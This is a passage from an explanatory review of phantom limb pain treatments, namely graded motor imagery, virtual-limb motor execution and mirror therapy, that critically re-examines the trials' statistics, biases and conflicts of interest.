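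Relative to the starting level, pain was significantly lower in the treated group at six weeks and at six months. According to the thesis, the difference at three months was not significant. The thesis also reports that the treated patients started with a median worst pain of 8 out of 10, against 6 for the controls. At six weeks the medians were 2 and 2.5, so the treated group's pain fell much further largely because it started higher. People who start with more pain have more room to improve and show more regression to the mean. By three months the medians were 0 and 4, so the starting levels may not explain the whole difference, but in a trial of 21 people, a few patients can produce swings of this size.

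Limakatso also counted the patients whose pain fell by at least 3 points. The odds of such a fall were 10.5 times as high with the course (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 81), so the advantage could be slight or very large.

### The GraMI trial

Rierola-Fochs and colleagues ran the largest of the three trials for phantom limb pain. They recruited 36 people in Catalonia who rated their phantom pain at 3 out of 10 or more. Half followed GraMI at home for nine weeks, and the other half continued their usual treatment, which in practice meant drugs alone. The researchers who recorded the outcomes did not know who was in which group, but the patients did, and there was no sham course.

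| Median phantom pain, 0–10 | GraMI | Usual treatment | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.25 | 5 | p = 0.37 |
| After nine weeks of treatment | 3.25 | 5 | p = 0.02 |
| Twelve weeks later | 3 | 4 | p = 0.05 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect. The treated group's improvement reached the 2-point threshold and lasted until the follow-up, but by then the gap between the groups had narrowed because the controls had improved too. Rierola-Fochs and colleagues classify the change within the treated group as large and the difference between the groups as small. They found no significant improvement in quality of life, everyday function or depressive symptoms. The trial was too small to rule out modest improvements in these, but a patient whose pain drops by 2 points might hope to notice some change in daily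 life.

The home setting worked well. Everyone completed the nine weeks, and the app recorded that patients did about 91% of the exercises in the first two stages. The allocation of patients is a bigger concern. Under the 2022 protocol, an outsider was to assign patients using sealed envelopes. Instead, the principal investigator assigned them from a preset sequence in blocks of four, and then supervised the treatment. Anyone who knows that each block contains two treated patients and two controls can often predict the next assignment, and may then, even unintentionally, enrol a promising patient when the next place is in the treatment group.

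### A reconstruction of the success rates

Rierola-Fochs and colleagues counted a fall of at least 2 points as a success. They report that success was "7.85 times higher" with GraMI, and that the number needed to treat was 2.27, with a 95% interval from 2.03 to 2.51. The number needed to treat is how many patients must take the course to produce one additional success. The article does not give the numbers of successes, so the counts below are a reconstruction that reproduces its results.

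| | Pain fell by at least 2 points | Pain fell by less, or not at all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraMI | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Usual treatment | 3 | 15 | 18 |

The odds of success are 11 to 7 in the treated group and 3 to 15 in the control group, so the odds ratio is (11 × 15) ÷ (7 × 3), or about 7.86. The chance of success is 61% with GraMI and 17% without it, so success is about 3.7 times as likely with GraMI, not 7.85 times. The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the difference between those chances. That difference is 8 in 18, or 0.444, which gives 2.25. Rounding it to 0.44 first gives the published 2.27.

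The published interval is much harder to reproduce. The standard error of the difference between two proportions is

√(0.611 × 0.389 ÷ 18 + 0.167 × 0.833 ÷ 18) ≈ 0.145.

The ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.444, from about 0.16 to 0.73. The corresponding numbers needed to treat range from roughly 1.4 to 6.2. The data are therefore compatible with anything from one extra success for every six patients to more than one for every two. The published interval, from 2.03 to 2.51, is too narrow for a sample of 36 patients.

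The follow-up figures have the same problem. Rierola-Fochs and colleagues report a number needed to treat of 3.03, with a confidence interval from 2.79 to 3.27. Both this interval and the earlier one extend exactly 0.24 either side of the estimate, but each should be lopsided, and their widths should differ. The follow-up result would fit 12 successes out of 18 in one group and six out of 18 in the other, which would give a standard interval of about 1.6 to 39. Only 16 people in each group attended the follow-up, so the calculation also seems to include four people whose pain was not measured then.

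### Why the trial was so small

The trial's sample size was based on an earlier result that should not have been used to set it. Rierola-Fochs, Terradas-Monllor and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility study of a home-based graded motor imagery intervention (GraMI protocol)*, had tried the course in a study of 20 people. For the main trial, they used an average fall in pain of 2.85 points with a standard deviation of 1.76. They gave the effect size as 1.94, but 2.85 divided by 1.76 is 1.62.

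The larger problem is that this effect measures change from before to after treatment, whereas the main trial had to detect a difference between two groups, which is usually much smaller. In the feasibility study, the difference between groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.054).

An effect of 1.94 is so large that the software calculated a required sample of only six patients. The researchers multiplied this by five, for five recruitment centres, and added 20% for dropouts, which gave 36. Multiplying by the number of centres made the trial bigger but did not correct the original figure. The 2022 protocol had used a more cautious effect size of 0.81 and planned for 50 patients.

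A trial with 18 patients in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference close to one standard deviation, which is a large effect. It would usually miss a smaller true effect, and when such an effect did reach significance, chance would have made it look larger than it was. The positive result is still evidence that the course helps, but it probably overstates the benefit.

### What a comparison with routine care cannot show

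In a 2023 review published before the GraMI trial, Limakatso and colleagues pooled Moseley's nine amputees with the 21 from Cape Town. Graded motor imagery reduced pain by 21 mm more than routine care on the 100 mm line at six weeks (95% interval 11 to 32 mm), and by 31 mm more at six months. The whole six-week interval exceeds the review's 10 mm threshold, and the two trials had similar results. However, the reviewers rated the certainty as very low because the trials had few patients and a high risk of bias. The review's lead author had also run one of the two trials.

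All three trials compared the course with some form of routine care, so natural recovery and regression to the mean are unlikely to explain the whole difference, though the uneven starting levels in Cape Town make this less certain there. But the treated patients also had a new treatment, a reason to expect it to work, and hours of daily practice. In Cape Town, Limakatso treated them in person and told them that their pain came from changes in the brain, which the course would retrain. In Catalonia, both groups received a talk about brain plasticity and the importance of rehabilitation, and weekly phone calls. One group then received home visits and a course based on that talk, while the other was told to carry on as before. Some of the controls may have been disappointed, which could make their ratings worse and the course look better.

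This also undermines a comparison with drugs that both Limakatso and Rierola-Fochs and colleagues make. They conclude that graded motor imagery compares well because its numbers needed to treat are lower than those for drugs such as amitriptyline (5.2) and pregabalin (8). Drug trials usually measure success against a placebo, which removes the effect of expecting to improve, but the trials of graded motor imagery leave that effect in. A fair comparison would need to test graded motor imagery against a sham course that patients found equally convincing.

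Even if the whole advantage came from the exercises, these trials could not show that the stages are needed. None had a group that went straight to the mirror or took the stages in a different order. The GraMI trial measured pain only before the course, at its end and 12 weeks later, so the relief could have begun with the pictures in the first week or with the mirror in the seventh.

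## The view that trying to move the phantom matters more than seeing it

Patients who use a mirror usually watch a limb move while trying to move the phantom along with it. *The Stochastic Entanglement and Phantom Motor Execution Hypotheses* (Ortiz-Catalan, 2018) argues that trying to move the phantom relieves the pain, and that seeing the movement is at most an aid. Ortiz-Catalan, who also co-wrote the 2025 review of mirror therapy protocols, was then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The Chalmers group built a treatment based on this idea, using a virtual limb that moves only when the patient tries to move the phantom. In a large trial comparing it with imagined movement, patients who only imagined moving did just as well.

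### Idle circuits and a chance link to pain

After an amputation, the nerve circuits that moved the hand and received its sensations lose their normal function. Ortiz-Catalan, quoted in the O&P EDGE's *New theory for phantom limb pain points way to better treatment*, describes them as "idle—but not silent". Their neurons still fire now and then, sometimes at the same moment as neurons in the network that produces pain. Neurons that fire together tend to strengthen their connections, a principle known as Hebb's law. Normally such coincidences have no effect, but the idle circuits are unstable, so a chance link can last. Activity in the missing hand's circuits can then set off pain. Ortiz-Catalan calls this stochastic entanglement ("stochastic" means random).

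The proposed treatment applies Hebb's law in reverse, on the principle that "neurons that fire apart, wire apart". If the patient repeatedly uses the hand's circuits without activating the pain network, the link between them should weaken. Demanding practice should also occupy those circuits, leaving less capacity for processing pain.

Chance helps to explain why only some amputees have phantom pain, and why it may begin immediately or years later. The mismatch theory does not easily explain either fact, because every amputee has the mismatch. Ortiz-Catalan also points out that amputees see healthy limbs all day and still hurt, and that a purely cosmetic prosthesis does not seem to reduce phantom pain, although it looks like a limb. Regular use of a working prosthesis, however, is associated with less pain. Ortiz-Catalan (2026), in *Theoretical foundations of Progressive Motor Training (PMT)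 for Phantom Limb Pain*, adds that if the mismatch caused the pain, moving the phantom should make it worse, yet people who can move their phantom tend to report less pain. The findings on working prostheses and phantom movement are correlations, though, and people may use a prosthesis more, or move the phantom more freely, because they hurt less.

Chance also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since almost any pattern of onset is consistent with it. If the hypothesis is right, phantom pain should be more common after losing an arm than after losing a leg, because losing an arm leaves more circuits idle. Some surveys find this difference, but researchers already knew of it in 2018, so it is weak support. Patients whose surgeons rerouted the severed nerves into muscles in the stump are harder for the hypothesis to explain. They control a prosthesis with the original circuits of the missing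 arm, yet some still have phantom pain. Ortiz-Catalan replies that such a prosthesis typically restores up to three of the hand's 27 independent movements, which may leave most of the circuits idle.

The hypothesis makes clearer predictions about treatment. Patients should improve if they exercise the neural circuits that controlled the missing limb, whether or not they see anything that looks like a limb, and the same training should help blind amputees.

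### From muscle signals to a virtual hand

Phantom motor execution can test these predictions better than a mirror because it measures the patient's effort to move the phantom. After an above-elbow amputation, the remaining upper-arm muscles contract in one pattern when the patient tries to close the missing hand and in another when they try to open it. Software can learn to tell these patterns apart, even though the muscles that moved the fingers are gone.

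A session lasts two hours. The therapist places electrodes on the skin of the stump, along with a marker that a webcam can follow. A virtual limb on a monitor demonstrates a set of movements, and the patient copies each one with the phantom while the software learns the muscle signals that go with it. After this, the patient controls the virtual limb in three kinds of practice:

- In augmented reality, a virtual arm attached to the stump moves when the patient tries to move the phantom.
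- In a racing game, phantom movements steer a car.
- In a virtual reality exercise, the patient moves a virtual arm to match a series of target postures.

Practice begins with a pair of opposite movements, such as opening and closing the hand, and builds up to moving several joints at once. The racing game matters to the argument because the patient sees a car rather than a limb. Ortiz-Catalan, Guðmundsdóttir and colleagues (2016), in *Phantom motor execution facilitated by machine learning and augmented reality*, note that the most lifelike view, with the arm in its proper place on the body, was used for only a third of the training.

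### The first patients

The first person to try the treatment was a 72-year-old man with a 48-year history of phantom pain, who felt his missing hand as a tightly clenched fist. Over 18 weekly sessions, his pain decreased to brief, occasional episodes. He then continued with a system at home, and the benefit lasted more than five years.

Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues followed this with a trial in 14 people who had lost an arm, had suffered phantom pain for an average of ten years and had tried at least one other treatment. After 12 sessions, their average 0–10 pain rating had fallen by 1.6 points, or 32%, and eight had improved by at least 2 points. The Pain Rating Index fell by 51%. (In this trial the index ran to 75 instead of 45, because patients scored each description of pain from 0 to 5.) Pain also disturbed their sleep 61% less. Six months later, the improvement on the 0–10 rating remained,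 but the improvement on the index had shrunk by 24%.

The researchers asked about pain before each session, because relief tends to peak straight afterwards, and told patients that the outcome was uncertain, to limit the effect of expectation. But they had no control group to account for regression to the mean. They thought it unlikely in people with such long-standing pain, and patients had to report steady pain for a month before enrolling, but pain that has lasted ten years can still fluctuate. The clinicians who gave the treatment also conducted the follow-up interviews, and Integrum, a company that might sell the device, partly funded four of the authors.

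### Phantom exercises without a mirror

If trying to move the phantom is enough, patients should also improve without any equipment. In phantom exercises, the patient puts the intact limb in the position the phantom seems to be in, moves both limbs in opposite directions and then returns them to the starting position. In *A comparison of the effects of mirror therapy and phantom exercises*, Anaforoğlu Külünkoğlu, Erbahçeci and Alkan (2019) studied 40 people who had lost a lower leg through injury. They assigned each person to either these exercises or mirror therapy, practised daily at home for four weeks.

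| Median phantom pain, 100 mm line | Mirror therapy | Phantom exercises |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| After four weeks | 7.5 | 22 |
| At three months | 2 | 12 |
| At six months | 0 | 6.5 |

Pain fell steeply in both groups, as the effort view predicts. But the mirror group improved significantly more, and its patients were moving the phantom too, so the extra relief could have come from the reflection or from more practice. Mirror patients trained for 15 minutes a day, while the others stopped after 15 repetitions, or sooner if the pain went away. There was no untreated group to show how far pain would have fallen anyway.

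The results are also surprisingly uniform. Every patient in the mirror group started at 45 mm or higher and finished the four weeks at 18 mm or lower. In the exercise group, everyone started at 42 mm or higher and finished at 27 mm or lower, so all 40 patients improved by at least 15 mm. Pain trials rarely produce results this uniform, so the trial needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

*Effects of phantom exercises on pain, mobility, and quality of life* (Zaheer, Malik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adding phantom exercises to mirror therapy helps. All 24 patients received mirror therapy and physiotherapy, and half also did 15 minutes of phantom exercises. After two weeks the groups did not differ significantly. After four weeks, average pain had fallen from 4.4 to 2.3 out of 10 with the exercises and from 4.3 to 3.6 without them (p = 0.003). The benefit could have come from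 15 more minutes of attention and practice of any kind, and the same physiotherapist allocated the patients to groups and made all the assessments.

The control group's starting scores also conflict with the trial's entry criterion, a rating of at least 4. If 12 people average 4.33 and none is below 4, their standard deviation is at most about 1.15, reached with 11 ratings of 4 and one of 8. Zaheer and colleagues report 1.67. Either some patients did not meet the criterion or the published figures contain an error.

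A 2015 trial that Aternali and Katz describe had a fairer comparison. Twenty-seven people who had lost a leg did 50-minute sessions of muscle relaxation, imagery and phantom exercises twice a week for four weeks, while 24 others exercised the stump for the same amount of time. According to Anaforoğlu Külünkoğlu and colleagues, pain fell significantly more in the first group. The equal session time makes extra attention a less likely explanation, but relaxation or imagery could have produced the benefit instead of the attempt to move.

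### Execution against imagery

Lendaro, Van der Sluis and colleagues (2024), in *Extended reality used in the treatment of phantom limb pain*, set out to separate trying to move the phantom from imagining the movement. They randomised 81 people at nine clinics in seven countries to an execution group or an imagery group, in a ratio of about two to one. One person's data went missing, which left 52 people in the execution group and 28 in the imagery group. Participants had had phantom pain for about ten years on average, and three-quarters had lost all or part of a leg.

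Both groups used the same equipment for 15 two-hour sessions. In the execution group, the software detected each attempted movement and moved the virtual limb to match. In the imagery group, the virtual limb moved by itself, and patients imagined moving the phantom in time with it. They wore electrodes too, and a warning appeared on the screen if their stump muscles contracted.

Lendaro and colleagues expected execution to bring more relief because it engages the motor system down to the muscles. Their main outcome was the change in the Pain Rating Index between the first assessment and the last session. The index fell by 9.35 points with execution and 10.03 with imagery (p = 0.75). In both groups, it fell by more than half in about seven in ten patients. The table also includes the weighted pain distribution, which combines how strong the pain is with how much of the day it lasts.

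| Average fall in pain since the start | Execution, last session | Imagery, last session | Execution, six months later | Imagery, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain Rating Index | 64.5% | 68.2% | 41.7% | 45.4% |
| 0–10 rating | 44.0% | 31.1% | 9.8% | 3.1% rise |
| Weighted pain distribution | 23.2% | 38.6% | 5.9% | 3.7% |

The trial was designed to detect a difference of 4 points on the index. A large p-value does not by itself show that two treatments are equal, and Lendaro and colleagues give no confidence interval, but their figures allow a rough one. The changes had standard deviations of 10.67 and 8.39 points, so the standard error of the difference is

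√(10.67² ÷ 52 + 8.39² ÷ 28) ≈ 2.2.

The 95% interval then runs from about 5 points in favour of imagery to a little under 4 in favour of execution. This counts against execution having an advantage as large as the researchers were looking for, but it could still be slightly better or slightly worse than imagery.

Some kinds of pain eased more than others. The share of patients who called their pain tiring or exhausting fell from 71% to 29%, and the share with shooting pain fell from 48% to 14%. The share with burning pain fell only from 48% to 33%, the smallest change among the common descriptions. Burning pain also responded poorly to mirror therapy, so it may have a cause that none of these treatments affects.

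The trial was double-blind in an unusual sense. The therapists knew which treatment they were giving, but the evaluators who recorded pain after the first visit did not. The patients knew whether they were moving the phantom or imagining it, but not that the trial was comparing the two. The researchers told everyone that their treatment had already proved effective. On questionnaires, the two groups did not differ in how much they expected to benefit or how credible they found the treatment. This makes the comparison between them fair, but both groups had good reason to expect relief, which could have enlarged the improvement in each.

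More people dropped out than the researchers had planned for. Six withdrew before their first session, and only 55 completed the treatment as intended. The researchers had scores for 63 of the 80 patients at the last session and 56 at six months, judging by the percentages reported for each description of pain. They estimated the missing scores statistically. No patient reported harm, but the trial had excluded people whose phantom pain rose above 4 out of 10 when they moved or imagined moving the phantom.

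Two authors worked for Integrum during the study and two others consulted for it. Ortiz-Catalan, the senior author, owned shares in the company and was an inventor on a related patent. The team still published a result that contradicted its own prediction. The commercial interests matter more for the claim that both treatments work, because both used the same technology.

The trial also can't show whether seeing the limb matters, because both groups watched a virtual limb. They could both have improved because seeing it relieved their pain. The poor results of imagery with closed eyes in the trial by Chan and colleagues would fit that explanation, but Chan's patients practised for only about seven hours in all, without a therapist beside them each time. To settle this, the researchers would have needed a third group that tried to move the phantom with the screen off.

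### Whether the relief is too large for a placebo effect

The trial also had no untreated or sham group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the exercises. Lendaro and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a placebo effect, but they think it played a minor part. Their reasons are that pain fell by more than 60%, compared with a typical improvement of about 20% in the placebo groups of drug trials for phantom pain, and that the relief outlasted the treatment.

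This argument depends on the Pain Rating Index. At the last session, all six figures in the table are above 20%, some only just. Six months later, only the index is still above 20%. By then, pain on the 0–10 rating had improved by 0.44 points from the start for execution patients and worsened by 0.13 points for imagery patients. The patients were using fewer or milder words for their pain, but they rated it almost as strong as before. Some of the lasting change on the index might come from repetition, since patients went through the same list of 15 descriptions at every session.

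The figure of 60% is also likely to be too high. The evaluators recorded pain at the end of each session, when relief tends to peak, although the group had deliberately avoided measuring it then in 2016. A month after the last session, the fall in the index had shrunk from 9.35 to 6.60 points with execution and from 10.03 to 7.86 with imagery. Therapists took the starting scores and evaluators took all the later ones, so some of the change may come from the switch of interviewer. The results also depend on how the researchers estimated missing patients' scores. When they instead assumed that each dropout's pain had stayed at its last recorded level, the falls were 55% and 43%.

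The 20% figure is also the wrong benchmark, because taking a placebo pill involves much less than this treatment did. These patients spent about 30 hours with a therapist, used impressive equipment and had heard that the treatment worked. In 2018, Ortiz-Catalan wrote that placebo effects can exceed the commonly cited 30%, and that sophisticated technology can add to them by raising expectations. Lendaro and colleagues acknowledge that patients' close relationship with their therapists could have influenced the results. They reply that people who used virtual reality at home, without a therapist, have had similar relief, but the trial they cite was of back pain.

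None of this proves that the relief was a placebo effect. The fall of more than 40% on the index, six months after treatment in people who had been in pain for a decade, may well include some real benefit, but its size is not good evidence of that.

### An explanation after the fact, and a combined treatment

Ortiz-Catalan had not expected imagery to do so well, because earlier trials of imagery alone had failed. The researchers re-examined the training and found that the imagery patients had practised more movements, and more complex ones. They could imagine moving several joints from the first session. The execution patients spent most of their sessions on simple movements of a couple of joints, because the software had to be trained to tell their muscle signals apart. Ortiz-Catalan suggests that imagining complex movements engaged more of the cortex, while performing simple ones engaged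 more of the deeper brain. If so, the two groups may have used the missing limb's circuits about equally overall.

That may be true, but nobody scanned the patients' brains. This explanation also makes the hypothesis more flexible, since better results from execution would have supported it and equal results now fit it too. Ortiz-Catalan proposes tests that could count against the hypothesis. The most useful would compare execution with imagery again, using the same movements and the same amount of practice for both. If the hypothesis is right, execution should work better. If the two worked equally well again, the explanation based on complexity would fail.

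The other tests include trials of a new treatment, progressive motor training, which combines the two methods. A virtual limb demonstrates a movement, and the patient tries to perform it with the phantom. Patients who cannot move the phantom imagine the movement instead, and the program adds harder movements as control improves. Because the method needs no electrodes, it suits people with open wounds, damaged nerves or no stump, and they can begin soon after surgery. Ortiz-Catalan hopes that early training might prevent phantom pain by keeping the phantom mobile. The evidence for this comes from 14 people with an arm numbed by a nerve block. About two and a half hours after the block, 79% could move their phantom hand, but by six hours only 57% could. Only one of the 14 reported phantom pain. However, a few hours of numbness is very different from an amputation, and no trial has yet tested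 early training.

### Shorter training in wartime Ukraine

Ksenchyna, Huk and colleagues, in *Myoelectric and Progressive Motor Training for Phantom Limb Pain*, report the first use of the combined treatment, at two clinics in Vinnytsia. They treated 19 men with a median age of 37, all of whom had already tried mirror therapy. Eight did phantom motor execution, and the other 11, whose muscle signals were unusable, did progressive motor training. Each man had at most nine sessions, which lasted only 30 minutes each.

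On a 100-point scale, median pain fell from 70 to 30 with execution and from 60 to 25 with progressive training, and it was slightly lower a month later. Only ten of the 19 men completed all nine sessions, because hospitals kept transferring them. Two men with painful neuromas got no relief from their phantom pain, which fits the view that training the brain does little for pain that starts in a damaged nerve.

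The study shows that overstretched clinics can deliver these treatments, but it had no control group, and three of its authors own shares in a company that has applied for related patents. The results also give some reason to doubt that relief depends on the amount of practice. The nine half-hour sessions totalled four and a half hours, less than a sixth of the time that patients spent in the trial by Lendaro and colleagues, yet the reported relief was similar. The extra hours may add little, or something other than the training may have produced much of the improvement in one or both studies.

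### Patients' accounts of imagery

The O&P EDGE's *Phantom Limb Pain Treatment Shows Promise* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers interviewed eight Dutch patients from the imagery group a month after treatment. The patients found the treatment mentally demanding but worthwhile when it helped. Most had less pain and better control of the phantom, but for some the pain had come back, and the researchers recommend occasional further sessions.

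*Regaining the intention to live after relief of intractable phantom limb pain* (Munoz-Novoa, van Veldhoven and colleagues) describes a Dutch man who lost a leg above the knee in 2011. Mirror therapy, nerve stimulation, surgery and strong opioids had not relieved his pain, and he slept two or three hours a night. A clinic had accepted him into the legal process for euthanasia, and he joined the trial as a last attempt at relief. He expected little and wondered after the first two sessions why he was doing it, but by the fifteenth session his pain had gone.

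A month later the pain was back, and he resumed the euthanasia process. The researchers withdrew him from the trial and gave him the imagery software to use at home, without electrodes. The pain disappeared again. After a year of home training he was still pain-free, had stopped taking painkillers and no longer wanted euthanasia.

His withdrawal also meant that the imagery group's three- and six-month averages relied on an estimate for him, although his pain was known to have returned.

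His pain went away with training, came back without it and went away again when he resumed, so natural recovery is an unlikely explanation. The therapist's attention is also less likely, because the researchers contacted him only occasionally while he trained at home. Expectation is harder to exclude, because by then he had already seen the treatment work. He credited his control of the phantom, especially the toes, which he could not move until about six weeks into the training. But he also said that watching the limb on the screen made the movements easier to imagine, so seeing it may have contributed even in his case.

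## The view that most of the relief is non-specific, and the tests against a covered mirror

Sceptics think most of the relief is non-specific, meaning that patients would have improved about as much with any treatment they found convincing, even one that didn't involve seeing the phantom limb or trying to move it. Makin (2021), in *Phantom limb pain: thinking outside the (mirror) box*, argues that there is no strong evidence that mirrors and similar treatments give consistent, lasting relief beyond that of a placebo.

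A treatment with no specific effect could still look successful. Many trials admit only people whose pain is bad, which makes regression to the mean likely. *Optimizing Rehabilitation for Phantom Limb Pain Using Mirror Therapy* (Bonin Pinto, Velez and colleagues, 2016) is the protocol for a large trial, discussed below, that was designed to admit only people whose pain had averaged at least 4 out of 10 in the previous week. Patients then learn a striking technique that they know is meant to help, and may spend hours with an interested therapist. Those who like the therapist, or have put in weeks of work, may unintentionally understate their pain.

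Makin also points out that games and headsets are absorbing, and that distraction relieves pain. In 2021, while Lendaro and colleagues were still running their trial comparing execution with imagery, Makin warned that patients who controlled the virtual limb might do better only because their task was more absorbing. Those patients did no better on the main outcome, so controlling the limb seems to have added little, through distraction or otherwise. But both groups watched a moving limb for two hours at a time, so distraction could still explain some of the relief in both.

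Makin also objects that the pain may start in the severed nerves. When doctors anaesthetised the cell bodies of these nerves, phantom pain eased rapidly and often disappeared until the drug wore off. If the signals behind the pain come from those nerves, it isn't obvious how a reflection could stop them. This weakens the theories behind mirror therapy, but it doesn't show that mirrors fail. The brain affects how much an incoming signal hurts, so a treatment that acts on the brain could relieve pain that began in a nerve.

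The sceptical view makes a testable prediction, which is that patients should improve about as much with a covered mirror.

### What covering the mirror can test

Comparing mirror therapy with a covered mirror is the most direct test of whether seeing the limb matters, because the reflection is the only planned difference between the groups. A comparison with nerve stimulation or imagined movement cannot isolate the effect of seeing the limb, because those treatments also differ from mirror therapy in other ways.

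However, patients who guess what the cloth means may expect less from the exercises. Some may feel worse, which would make the uncovered mirror look better than it is. According to the 2023 review by Limakatso and colleagues, the covered-mirror group in the trial by Chan and colleagues did about 16 mm worse than the imagery group, although the confidence interval just included no difference.

The covered mirror also still lets patients try to move the phantom, and according to Ortiz-Catalan, this effort is what relieves the pain. Equal results in the two groups would therefore count against the view that seeing the reflection relieves the pain, but not against his.

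Guessing and disappointment both favour the uncovered mirror, so an advantage for it may be partly an artefact. A finding of no advantage is more convincing because it occurred despite these biases, but only if the trial was large enough to detect an advantage, and most have been tiny.

Researchers can also test the effect of seeing movement when patients don't move themselves. Limakatso and colleagues include a trial of 20 people with leg amputations, in which some patients imagined movements and others watched limbs move. Pain was 5.5 mm lower in those who watched, but the 95% interval ran from 16.5 mm lower to 5.5 mm higher, so it is unclear which worked better.

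### Three trials with conflicting results

Brodie, Whyte and Niven (2007), in *Analgesia through the looking-glass*, tested a single session of mirror therapy in 80 people who had lost a leg. All of them repeatedly tried to move both legs together. Half saw the reflection of the intact leg where the missing one should be, and the rest saw only the intact leg. Those who saw the reflection felt significantly more movement in the phantom, but their pain eased no more than the other group's.

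This is a problem for both rival explanations. If seeing the limb relieves pain by making the phantom move, or if moving the phantom relieves pain on its own, the group with more phantom movement should have had more relief.

The trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only 15 of the 80 patients took part in the comparison of phantom pain, according to Moseley and colleagues. With seven or eight patients in each group, only a very large difference would have been detectable, and one session cannot show what a month of practice would do. About half the patients in each group reported complete relief, including those who saw no reflection. The attempted movement may have helped them, or their pain may have gone away temporarily on its own, as phantom pain often does. A group that only waited would have helped to separate these possibilities. The Physiotherapy Evidence Database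 rates the trial by Brodie and colleagues 5 out of 10, with no credit for blinding or for concealing the allocation.

Ramadugu, Nagabushnam and colleagues (2017), in *Intervention for phantom limb pain*, found the opposite with a longer course. They assigned 64 amputees in India to an uncovered or a covered mirror for four weeks. Everyone did the same exercises for 15 minutes a day, supervised by one of the researchers. Pain fell significantly more with the uncovered mirror (p < 0.0001). The covered-mirror group then used an uncovered mirror for four weeks and also improved. The relief in both groups lasted to the final assessment, at 12 weeks.

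Because both groups had the same supervision, a therapist's attention is unlikely to explain the difference. The person recording the pain scores did not know who had used which mirror, but the patients knew whether they could see a reflection, and so did the supervisor. The database gives the trial by Ramadugu and colleagues 6 out of 10 and lists its allocation as not concealed. The researchers also excluded the four people who dropped out, all from the covered-mirror group. If those four left because the exercises weren't helping, excluding them would have made the covered mirror look better than it was.

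The control patients' later improvement is less informative, because patients switched only from the covered mirror to the uncovered one. More time, more practice or new hope could have produced the improvement. If those patients knew from the start that the cover would come off after four weeks, they had little reason to expect relief before then.

### The trial of mirrors with brain stimulation

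Gunduz, Pacheco-Barrios and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Combined and Alone Transcranial Motor Cortex Stimulation and Mirror Therapy*, report the largest of these trials. The 112 participants had all lost a leg through injury. Each received two treatments, either of which could be real or a sham:

| | Real brain stimulation | Sham brain stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered mirror | Both treatments real | Only the mirror real |
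| Covered mirror | Only the stimulation real | Both treatments sham |

The stimulation was a weak current through the scalp over the motor cortex, for 20 minutes on each of ten days. In the sham, the current ran for only the first 30 seconds. Patients feel the current mainly when it starts, so the sham is much harder to tell from the real treatment than a covered mirror is. The mirror course was 20 sessions of 15 minutes over four weeks. Under the protocol, a therapist taught the exercises during the first two weeks, and patients then continued alone at home, where nobody could check that a covered mirror stayed covered.

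This is called a factorial design, and its advantage is that every patient counts in both comparisons. To test the mirror, researchers compare everyone in the top row with everyone in the bottom row, about 56 people in each group.

Real stimulation reduced pain by about 1 point out of 10 more than the sham (p = 0.04). Gunduz and colleagues report no such benefit from the mirror. The two treatments did not significantly strengthen each other, although the team had expected the combination to work best. The trial also fell short of its planned 132 participants.

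The stimulation result also indicates how precisely the trial could measure the mirror's effect. A difference of 0.99 points with a p-value of 0.04 implies a standard error of about 0.48 points. The mirror comparison used the same people and the same scale, so its standard error should be similar, and its 95% interval would extend about 0.9 points to either side of the estimate. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of about 1.3 points, but only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a benefit of 1 point. It could easily have missed a modest effect of seeing the limb, but would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the small early trials.

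Gunduz and colleagues also report an "overall effect size" of 1.19, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.47. This is probably the improvement from start to finish across all four groups. It can't be the effect of the stimulation, since a p-value of 0.04 in 112 people corresponds to an effect size of only about 0.4. If so, the patients improved a great deal on average, and most of that improvement came from something the groups shared, which included the leg exercises, the visits, the hope of relief and an entry rule that favoured people whose pain was worse than usual. The sceptics' explanation fits this well, but so does the view that trying to move the phantom relieves the pain.

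### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of mirror therapy reach contradictory conclusions from largely the same small set of trials, mainly because they compare the mirror with different things.

*Effects of mirror therapy on phantom limb sensation and phantom limb pain* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pooled nine trials. Only four of the comparisons were with a covered mirror. In the others, the control patients visualised movements, did exercises, or had touch or electrical stimulation. *Effectiveness of mirror therapy for phantom limb pain* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had a similar mix of controls, with a covered mirror in three of its ten trials, according to a table by Leal and colleagues. Both reviews conclude that mirror therapy works, at least in the short term.

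*Effect of mirror therapy in the treatment of phantom limb pain* (Guémann and colleagues, 2022) included only trials with a placebo. The mirror group had significantly less pain than the controls in only one of the five trials. The 2023 review by Limakatso and colleagues made both kinds of comparison and kept them separate.

| Review | Compared with | Advantage of mirror therapy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
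| Wang and colleagues | Mixed controls, 372 people | Effect size 0.81 (0.25 to 1.36) |
| Xie and colleagues | Mixed controls, within one month | Effect size 0.46 (0.13 to 0.79) |
| Limakatso and colleagues | Other treatments, 146 people | 13.1 mm (10.6 to 15.7) |
| Limakatso and colleagues | Covered mirror, 172 people | 4.4 mm (16.0 better to 7.2 worse) |

If pain scores have a standard deviation of 25 mm, Wang's effect size corresponds to about 20 mm and Xie's to about 12 mm. The two teams finished their searches within six weeks of each other, so the gap comes mostly from which trials and figures they chose. Results also varied widely among Wang's trials. I², the estimated share of that variation due to real differences rather than chance, was 82%. With results this varied, the average is a poor guide to what the next patient can expect.

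Limakatso and colleagues' figures don't firmly support the conclusion that the reflection is irrelevant. The table seems to suggest it, because mirror therapy appears to beat other treatments but not its own sham, and Limakatso and colleagues come close to saying it when they write that visual input "is not necessary" for reducing the pain.

The interval for the comparison with a covered mirror makes an average advantage of more than 16 mm unlikely, which counts against an effect as large as the 27 mm difference in the trial by Finn and colleagues. But the interval runs from a small disadvantage to an advantage above the reviewers' own 10 mm threshold for a worthwhile benefit, so it doesn't establish either that seeing the limb helps or that it does nothing.

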